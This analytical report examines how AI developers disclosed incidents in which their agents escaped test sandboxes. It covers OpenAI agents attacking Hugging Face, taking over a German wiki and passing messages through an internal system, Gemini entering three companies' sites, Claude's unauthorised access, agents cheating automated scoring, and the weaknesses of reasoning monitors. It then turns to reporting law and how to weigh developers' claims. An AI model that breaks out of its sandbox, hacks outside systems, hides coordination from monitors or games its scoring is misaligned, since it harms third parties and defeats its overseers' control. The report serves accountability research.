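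Google said the episode was not an example of "model misalignment". According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reports from the Journal and The Verge, the company called it a case of "mistaken identity". Gemini had mistaken real websites for part of the exercise and, Google says, stopped each time. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately".

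Google may be right about the model, but its reason doesn't explain why it stayed silent, because Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents and published them. Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since it had told its models that they had no internet access when they did. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, traces Google's incidents to the same kind of defect in the test environment. Google's models intruded on three companies' websites, whether the model or the test was at fault.

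Google had treated its incident as not reportable because it didn't count as misalignment, but OpenAI had used nearly the opposite argument two weeks earlier. When Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, the company said that it did consider this misalignment, but that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed. As long as developers define a reportable incident after the event, they can probably find a definition that lets them avoid reporting it.

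### Did one disclosure lead to others?

The theory of unravelling predicts that one company's report will prompt others to report. This happened at first. Anthropic wrote that it had begun its review in response to OpenAI's announcement, and it encouraged other developers to do the same. But the process then stalled, and Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after journalists had learned of them.

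The most likely reason is that outsiders didn't know which companies had anything to disclose. In August, Google could stay silent because outsiders couldn't distinguish it from developers that had never checked for incidents. Other developers that have reported nothing may have had no incidents.

A shared supplier weakened that protection. Anthropic named Irregular as its testing partner on 30 July, and The Verge later linked the firm to incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Google. Once one customer had reported a fault in such tests, reporters could ask the others about it, though it isn't known whether any reporter did. When one company discloses a problem, readers have good reason to ask its competitors whether they used the same tester, software or data centre, and whether they have looked for the same problem.

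Whether a company finds incidents also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. If it had reviewed a random sample of 10,000 of those runs, it would have missed all six about 64% of the time, and could then have truthfully reported that it found nothing. A company's statement that it found no similar incidents is therefore weak evidence unless the company says how many runs it searched and how it chose them.

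### How OpenAI's account grew

OpenAI described the events leading to the Hugging Face attack several times, and each version contained more bad news.

| Date | Source | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Blog post | Its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test with reduced safeguards |
| 28 July | Update to the post | The models had also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests |
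| 5 August | Talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had been exchanging messages since May and had broken into OpenAI's own systems |
| 26 August | Technical report and blog post | Staff had seen warning signs in late May, and responders had let a test continue after an alert on 27 June |
| Early September | Statement after the Reuters report | Agents had used the German wiki |
| Mid-September | Spokesperson's reply to a researcher's findings | OpenAI had privately told Hugging Face about further activity in May |

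OpenAI's later disclosures dated the start of the trouble earlier than its first post did. The first post implied that it began during a hacking test in July. At Black Hat, OpenAI's staff began their account with the start of a training run on 7 May. They also disclosed that the agents had caused an outage in early July, which had led OpenAI to investigate, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The main text of the August report begins with an event on 8 May, but a table at the end lists an unauthorised file from 20 April.

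OpenAI's most damaging admission is that its on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a test after a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had correctly connected the alert to agents that were using an internal system as a message board. After the outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and cancelled credentials, but it resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

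OpenAI also acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had observed both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. It said the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood the significance of these observations.

OpenAI did not explain why the team's observation had not reached those leaders. METR and Redwood Research could not explain it either, because the terms of their investigation excluded how OpenAI's staff had responded.

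OpenAI released some of the added detail under pressure. Two days after the first post, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, and Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information. OpenAI then said it would publish a technical report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report omitted the prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. It was also less technical than Hugging Face's account, which was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

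The sequence of accounts could reflect a slow investigation rather than a reluctance to disclose. OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, and it volunteered some very unflattering facts, including that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during a training run behind the main model and that its training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. A company that was only confirming what outsiders knew would have had no reason to publish this, or the alert of 27 June. The September disclosures are harder to defend.

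### What outsiders found in September

OpenAI's agents had used the German wiki for roughly two months before Reuters reported it. Researchers quoted by Import AI (2026) say the agents' activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out. This suggests that someone at the company shut them down. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this denial did not cover executives. The company did not say when it had learned of the episode.

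On 12 September, *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (Moon, 2026) reported that the agents had also attacked a service called RubyGems in May. OpenAI's August account of events before July did not include this attack.

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, found signs that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face from 13 May, two months before the main attack. He had given the published data on the wiki to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) gives a second-hand account of his evidence that the agents had compromised two user accounts, mapped part of the platform's network and sent its servers unusually formatted files.

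OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri confirmed that the company had privately notified Hugging Face after reviewing these findings. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found direct evidence that the May activity led to the July attack.

OpenAI had already disclosed part of this. Cross credits it with admitting one use of a Hugging Face credential, but the August report describes two episodes. On 13 May an agent used a leaked credential to look for a file, and on 26 May agents used other credentials to create material on the platform. Wiedermann-Möller showed that the activity went further and looked like reconnaissance. Unlike him, OpenAI had the agents' records, so either its investigation missed the pattern or it chose a milder description, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

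Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes a much larger set of evidence. Staff at a start-up learned that the agents had tried in June to use its product, and after two weeks of searching they found more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that the agents had left on the public web. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence, but it had not known about this collection, which had been public for over two months.

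Volunteers' findings should also be read with caution. By 10 September one group had linked at least 14 websites to AI agents, but most of the finds were small, many had not been independently confirmed, and the group had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

These discoveries do not clearly contradict OpenAI's earlier statements, which were carefully worded. On 28 July the company wrote that it had not identified other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. By Grossman's reasoning, such wording implies that lesser incidents exist, and OpenAI listed a few in the same update. A statement that it knew of no other incidents would have been easier to prove false.

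### Why California did not require a report

California said the Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53. Most of the law's categories require deaths, injuries or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems, but nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests the damage came near that amount.

The category for models that deceive their own developer fits better. OpenAI's agents got around controls, but the deception was mainly aimed at automated scoring, not people. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor could argue that it did, because OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. Whether a developer must report an incident it describes this way should not depend on a fine legal distinction.

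The same gap applies to the other cases. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover events like the takeover of the wiki. New York's shorter deadline makes no difference for events that companies don't have to report.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two days. The European Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report about the wiki, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

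Officials can compare confidential reports with a company's public statements, ask for more detail and warn other developers. Companies may also be more frank in reports that won't reach the press. But readers of California's yearly summaries may learn only how many critical incidents companies reported, not which company was responsible, how long it had known or whether it told the victims. The total won't include the Hugging Face attack unless OpenAI reported it voluntarily. A total of zero for 2026 would mean only that no incident met a very high threshold.

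### Counting and investigating incidents

METR has counted 44 incidents, many more than the table of disclosures contains, so the famous cases were not isolated. But the total depends heavily on what counts as one incident. Anthropic grouped six test runs into three incidents because four of the runs hit the same organisation. The attack on Hugging Face is usually treated as one incident, although Redwood Research reports that about 700 agents took part.

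Readers also can't tell from the count which developer is most careful, because a company that searches its records and publishes the results can have a higher count than a less careful one that never looks. To compare rates, they would need the number of test runs at each company, which Anthropic gave for its review, and some assurance that the companies had searched equally hard.

The independent investigations that METR proposed would reveal more about what developers do, but OpenAI's agreement with the investigators left out three of the topics in METR's proposal. One was how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI covered this in its own report, but nobody outside the company has confirmed its analysis. Another was the wider pattern of incidents, much of which volunteers and reporters uncovered within weeks of the official reports.

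An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could have found out when staff first learned of the wiki and who decided not to announce it. Volunteers can recover what agents left on public websites, but they can't see who read the alerts. This supports Arnold and Llerena's proposal for a federal body that can compel documents.

### Did the companies make the promised fixes?

OpenAI and Anthropic each promised changes. The promises to publish something are the easiest to check.

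| Promise | Later evidence | Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will publish a technical report "in the coming weeks" | It did so on 26 August, about five weeks after its first post | Kept |
| METR and Redwood Research will publish their terms, scope and findings | They did so on the same day | Kept |
| OpenAI will impose stricter controls on research, even if this slows it down | OpenAI says that it has, and that its largest planned training run was on hold in late August | Cannot be checked |
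| OpenAI will expand its monitoring of agents during training and tests | OpenAI says that this is now mandatory for its most capable models, and outsiders found weaknesses in its monitoring in October | Cannot be checked |
| Anthropic will monitor tests more closely and check its suppliers more rigorously | Anthropic later published a list of changes | Cannot be checked |
| Anthropic will arrange a review by METR | METR had published none by 5 December | No code, because there was no deadline |

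In an earlier saved version of its July post, OpenAI promised a report "in the coming weeks." The company has since replaced that promise with a link to the finished report. This edit is harmless, but it shows why a reader who wants to check a promise should keep a copy of the post.

OpenAI's main fix is to have software read the agents' reasoning and alert staff when it finds something dangerous. The company says that if its current system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew the outcome of that attack and had used hindsight to improve its methods for detecting such behaviour, so the system may not do as well on a different kind of incident.

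Better alerts also wouldn't have been enough in June, because OpenAI's staff had a warning two weeks before the attack and decided to let the test continue. The more relevant change is a new rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI published the numbers of severe alerts and pauses, outsiders could begin to judge whether staff follow the rule.

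The fix has another weakness. Nolan reports that in OpenAI's tests, the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever Astra-class models use tools, but this wider coverage may not make up for less informative reasoning.

OpenAI also said in early September that it would publish a framework within weeks for deciding when to disclose such incidents. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the report on the wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have disclosed that episode immediately, and should report later ones faster and in more detail. A useful framework would set a deadline that runs from when any employee identifies an incident. If the deadline ran only from when senior leaders understood the incident's importance, OpenAI could have met a short deadline in July despite the warnings in May and June.

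Anthropic's fixes are harder to assess because its first post described them in general terms, such as "improving our investigation tooling", without figures or dates. Its later post on the changes still described the METR review as a plan, so the public account of what Claude did in those six runs comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

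## How to turn a disclosure into an estimate of practice

Readers often have to decide how far to rely on a developer's account before any outsider has confirmed it. They can estimate the probability that the developer did what it says by starting with how often similar claims have proved true, then adjusting for the particular disclosure. The arithmetic is simple, but there is little evidence to base the numbers on.

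The estimate is easier to check later if the reader works in this order:

1. Fix the claim. Copy the exact words and reduce them to one statement about conduct that is either true or false, such as "outside experts tested the released version for three weeks".
2. Ask what a false version would cost the developer, considering who could expose it, how soon, and what the company would lose.
3. Look up how earlier claims in the same kind of document turned out.
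4. Set a starting probability that the claim is true, without giving any weight yet to this disclosure.
5. Update that probability by asking how much more likely an honest developer would be to publish the disclosure than a dishonest or careless one.
6. Write down what new evidence would change the result.

A reader who sets the starting probability after reading a persuasive system card will probably set it too high, and will then raise it again because of the same card.

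### Evidence from other industries

AI developers have made too few checkable promises for a starting probability to be estimated from those alone, so it helps to look at an industry with a longer record. Since 1987, American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. Researchers can compare those figures with what the same companies say about themselves, which nobody can yet do for AI safety.

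The closest parallel to an AI safety pledge is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association started in October 1989, after the disaster at Bhopal in India damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members agreed to ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When researchers studied the scheme a decade later, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

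King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members across 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. They estimated that if a firm had a 9% chance of being a member, an otherwise similar firm with relative emissions one standard deviation higher would have about a 12% chance.

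Members also improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation a year, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. Members may have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The safer conclusion is therefore that membership did not predict faster improvement, rather than that it slowed members down.

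A similar scheme among American nuclear operators seems to have worked much better. King and Lenox cite research crediting it with a large reduction in accident risk, and point out that a government regulator backed it. The industry body twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance.

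Studies disagree about whether companies that disclose more also pollute less. Patten (2002) found that the heavier polluters among 131 American firms disclosed more about the environment in their annual reports, even after allowing for size and industry, according to *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016). But *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008), which looked at environmental reports and company websites instead of annual reports, found that heavier polluters disclosed less among 191 firms in the five most polluting American industries.

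Clarkson and his co-authors also separated disclosures that outsiders could verify from those they couldn't. Of the 95 items in their index, 79 were checkable, such as emissions figures compared with earlier years, and 16 were not, such as claims to be committed to the environment. Both kinds of disclosure were weakly related to actual pollution. A firm ranked ten places cleaner in its industry ranked about 1.6 places higher for checkable disclosure and 0.9 places higher for uncheckable disclosure.

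In *Environmental Performance, Economic Performance, and Environmental Disclosure*, Clarkson (2012) reported that uncheckable items made up 34% of the average disclosure score among good environmental performers and 51% among poor ones. Both groups disclosed a similar amount overall, so the share of uncheckable items was a better guide to their performance than the length of their reports.

Cho and colleagues combined 16 studies covering 2,672 companies and found an average correlation between disclosure and performance of 0.013, which is effectively zero. But the results varied much more than chance would explain, so the average may conceal real relationships that run in opposite directions, and it does not settle the disagreement. Two of the studies they reviewed found that the best and worst performers both disclosed more than those in the middle. If that is common, a long report could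 come from one of the best performers or one of the worst.

Climate targets are closer to the dated promises that AI developers make. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions fell due in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (about 8%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped mentioning them and never disclosed the outcome. Some of the 320 had set absolute targets, so their results could be worked out from published emissions, and 63% of them would have missed. If the same share applies to all 320, about 72% of the 1,041 companies met their targets.

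In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a language model to measure what share of the climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports from large companies lacked specifics. In their main estimates, that share was three to eight percentage points higher at companies that publicly backed a voluntary disclosure framework, and four to six points lower at companies that investors had singled out for pressure. A higher share of vague commitments was associated with faster growth in total emissions from 2017 to 2020, but not from 2010 to 2020, so that result needs more caution.

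### What carries over to AI

The reasons behind these findings apply to AI better than the numbers do. Responsible Care let chemical firms set their own targets, and no outsider checked their progress, so a heavily polluting firm could join with little effort and gain some protection from criticism. AI safety frameworks mostly have the same weakness. The case for preferring checkable statements also applies to AI, because in any industry it depends on how much a false statement would hurt the firm that made it.

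The finding that worse firms were more eager to join probably doesn't apply to AI developers. Governments invited nearly all the leading developers to make the White House and Seoul commitments, so signing is weak evidence that a company is better or worse than the others.

The biggest difference is in measurement. AI has no equivalent of the emissions register, and carelessness may not produce anything to measure for years. While a factory with poor controls pollutes every day, a developer that skips a test for dangerous capabilities may have a clean record until one of its models turns out to have the capability.

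There are also too few AI developers for this kind of statistics. METR lists frameworks from twelve companies, and with a sample that small, a correlation between disclosure and conduct would have to exceed about 0.58 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Reliably detecting a relationship as weak as the one in the study of 191 polluters would take roughly 300 companies. Anyone who claims to have shown statistically that more open AI developers are more careful has almost certainly overstated the evidence.

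The leading AI developers face much more scrutiny than most companies with climate targets. Only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets got any press coverage for it, while a broken promise at OpenAI or Anthropic is often news within days. A false claim therefore does them more harm, at least where outsiders can detect it. But they also face more competitive pressure than chemical firms did in the 1990s, few of which thought that a three-month delay could lose them the lead in their industry.

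### The record so far

Seventeen of the AI cases have a code for follow-through. The table files each under the kind of document it concerns.

| Document | Kept | Kept late | Narrowed | Reinterpreted after the fact | Broken | Cannot be checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety frameworks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| External evaluation reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
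| Incident reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Other pledges | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 17 |

The system-card cases are the White House signatories' reports on capabilities, Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4o. The framework cases are Anthropic's publication of a framework for SB 53, xAI's late publication of its own, Anthropic's two narrowed commitments, the disputes over xAI's honesty limit and OpenAI's safeguards, and the Seoul signatories that published nothing. The external evaluation case is the promise that METR and Redwood Research would publish their terms and findings. The incident-report cases are OpenAI's promised technical report and three sets of promised fixes. The other pledges are the insider-threat programmes and OpenAI's promise of computing power.

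Most of these cases became known when critics or reporters noticed a problem, so they are not a random sample. They also aren't independent, since 11 of the 17 concern OpenAI or Anthropic, and four of those 11 come from one episode, the attack on Hugging Face. The totals depend on what counts as a case. The Seoul promise appears once, as broken, but counting it separately for each company would give eight broken promises and twelve kept, some of them late.

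Even so, all six promises that developers kept, on time or late, were promises to publish something. Outsiders have not confirmed that developers kept any of the ten promises to do anything else, such as holding back a model or monitoring agents more closely. This is partly because outsiders can see whether a company has published something, but a company can improve its monitoring without their being able to see it. But developers narrowed or reinterpreted four of the ten, and those four would all have restricted what the company could do or required more protection.

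If "kept late" counts as kept, and the narrowed, reinterpreted and broken promises count as not kept, developers followed through in between 6 and 12 of the 17 cases, or 35% to 71%. The range comes entirely from the six cases that nobody can check. The climate figure of about 72% is just above this range.

The starting probability that a developer will keep a promise should therefore depend on what it promised. For a promise to publish a particular document by a particular date, 80% seems reasonable. For a promise that would stop a company from releasing a valuable model, 40% is more prudent, and lower still if the company has never had to keep that promise after a rival's launch. These figures are judgements informed by a handful of cases, and another reader could reasonably choose 70% and 30%.

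The record is of almost no use for judging statements about what a developer has already done, such as how long it tested a model. The table contains only one such statement, about GPT-4o, and outsiders cannot check it. A starting estimate of 50% for these statements mostly reflects the lack of evidence. A reader could start somewhat higher if the statement concerns catastrophic risk and SB 53 applies, because a false statement could then lead to a lawsuit.

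### Updating the estimate

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a disclosure is from a developer that behaves as claimed than from one that does not. To use it, the reader turns the starting probability into odds, multiplies, and turns the result back into a probability:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1, that a developer closely monitors its AI agents during internal tests.

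In the first example, the developer has published only the sentence "We closely monitor our agents during testing," which gives no details that an outsider could check. Perhaps 90% of developers that monitor their agents would publish such a sentence, and perhaps 75% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 90/75, or 1.2. The new odds are 1.2 to 1. That is a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, which is only slightly above the original 50%.

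In the second example, the developer reports that its monitoring software caught agents breaking into another company's system. It gives the date, says that its staff took nine hours to respond, and names the other company, which could contradict the account. The report is embarrassing, and a developer without working monitoring would seldom have the details to write it. If 20% of developers that monitor their agents would publish such a report in a given year, and 5% of the others would, the ratio is 4. The odds that this developer monitors its agents rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Most developers that monitor their agents would not publish such a report, but that doesn't weaken the evidence, because the change in the odds depends only on the ratio of the two percentages.

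Both ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI developers. The table shows how much the estimate depends on them and on the starting probability.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15% | 41% | 74% |
| 1.2 | 23% | 55% | 83% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | 71% | 91% | 98% |

A ratio of 1.2 moves the reader's probability by at most about five points, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting probability. A ratio of 4 moves it much more, but a reader who starts at 20% only reaches 50% after reading a detailed, damaging admission. A reader who is unsure whether the ratio in the second example is 2 or 10 should give a range of 67% to 91%.

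The pollution figures show roughly how large real ratios are. Checkable items made up 66% of the disclosure scores of good performers and 49% of those of poor performers, so a point of checkable disclosure was about 1.3 times as typical of a good performer as of a poor one. For uncheckable items the ratio was about 0.7, so they were slightly more typical of a poor performer. By these figures, 1.2 is too high for a vague assurance. They also suggest that checkability alone doesn't justify a ratio as high as 4. The ratio in the second example is high mainly because the disclosure hurts the developer and would be hard for a careless one to write.

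Anything that nearly every company publishes must have a ratio close to 1. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of the large American firms in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025. Suppose half of all the firms in the index were serious about emissions and every serious firm had a target. Then 68% of the other half must have had one too, and the ratio would be only about 1.5. The same applies to system cards, which the leading AI developers now publish for most major releases.

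The ratio for an admission also falls sharply if the developer had little choice about making it. For example, most careless developers will confirm a story that a journalist already has. If 90% of careful developers and 75% of careless ones confirm it, the ratio falls to 1.2, the same as for the vague assurance.

Several disclosures from one company should not each get the full likelihood ratio. If a company publishes one of five vague assurances, it will usually publish the other four, so all five together should raise the estimate little more than one would. Counting each at 1.2 would multiply the odds by about 2.5 and raise the estimate from 50% to 71%.

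The last step is to write down in advance what would change the estimate, which makes unwelcome evidence harder to explain away. In the second example, the reader might decide that confirmation from a named outside tester would be five times as likely if the monitoring worked as described. That confirmation would raise the original odds of 4 to 1 to 20 to 1, or about 95%. Dated internal records showing that the developer had switched the software off for most of the year might be 20 times as likely if the claim were false. Those records would lower the original odds to 1 to 5, or about 17%.

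The estimate only needs to be precise enough for the decision. If a hospital would refuse to buy a product unless it was at least 95% likely that the developer monitors it as claimed, it doesn't matter whether the estimate is 55% or 80%. In either case, the hospital needs an outside test or a contract that makes the developer pay for failures.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

A common mistake is to count a developer's general reputation twice, first in the starting probability, where it belongs, and again when judging the document. Suppose a reader admires a company and starts at 67% instead of 50%, which is reasonable if the company has kept its word before. If the reader then also gives its vague assurance a ratio of 2.4, twice what the same assurance would get from anyone else, the estimate comes out at 83%. With the correct ratio of 1.2, it is 71%. A reader can check for this mistake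 by rereading the assurance with a disliked rival's name in it. If it now seems empty, the reader was crediting it with the company's reputation.

Readers can also mistake a developer's candour for evidence that its model is safe. Anthropic's account of the escape by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was believable, but it gave readers no reason to think the model safer. Readers should separately estimate how likely it is that the developer is telling the truth, that it is careful and that the model is dangerous, because one admission can raise all three estimates.

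The opposite mistake is to punish the developer that discloses most, as happened with the climate targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The three companies that got press coverage were all among the 26. The researchers found no penalty for companies that kept quiet about missing their targets. Shares in two of the three companies the press covered, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did four to six percentage points worse than expected around the time of the articles, though two cases are weak evidence.

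Readers can press a developer for more information without punishing it for what it has already disclosed. Two days after OpenAI's first post on the Hugging Face attack, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency. Those calls were a reasonable response to a short first account. The later Google and Meta cases showed that it would have been unfair to conclude that OpenAI's agents behaved worse than those of developers that had published nothing.

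Treating silence as neutral does as much damage as punishing candour, and the climate study lets readers estimate how much. If 63% of all the silent companies missed their targets, then about 70% of the companies that missed went silent, compared with 16% of those that succeeded. A company that missed was therefore about 4.4 times as likely to go silent. A reader who found that a company no longer mentioned its target should have lowered their estimate of its chance of success from the overall rate of 72% to about 37%.

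Silence from an AI developer should usually change the estimate less, because the developer may have a good reason for it or may never have promised to report the result. Silence matters most when a company stops disclosing something it used to disclose, as Anthropic did with some details about contaminated training data. A company that has published a figure three times has shown that it can collect the figure and publish it safely, so most innocent explanations for omitting it no longer apply.

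Finally, firms learn to produce whatever earns them credit. Bingler and colleagues chose a language model over a keyword search partly because earlier research had shown that companies adjust the wording of their reports to suit the software that reads them. Companies that announced climate targets got better environmental ratings and more favourable coverage, and on average they lost neither when they missed the targets. It therefore made sense for a company to announce a target whether or not it expected to meet it.

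If readers of system cards begin to reward dates and named testers, careless developers will add dates and hire testers who ask few questions. If readers reward admissions, developers will find small, harmless failures to admit. A likelihood ratio that was about right in 2026 could then be much too high two years later, even though the documents look better. Readers can slow this down by varying which details they check. They can also give the most credit for steps that remain difficult even when everyone knows readers look for them, such as letting outsiders choose which records to examine and publish what they find.
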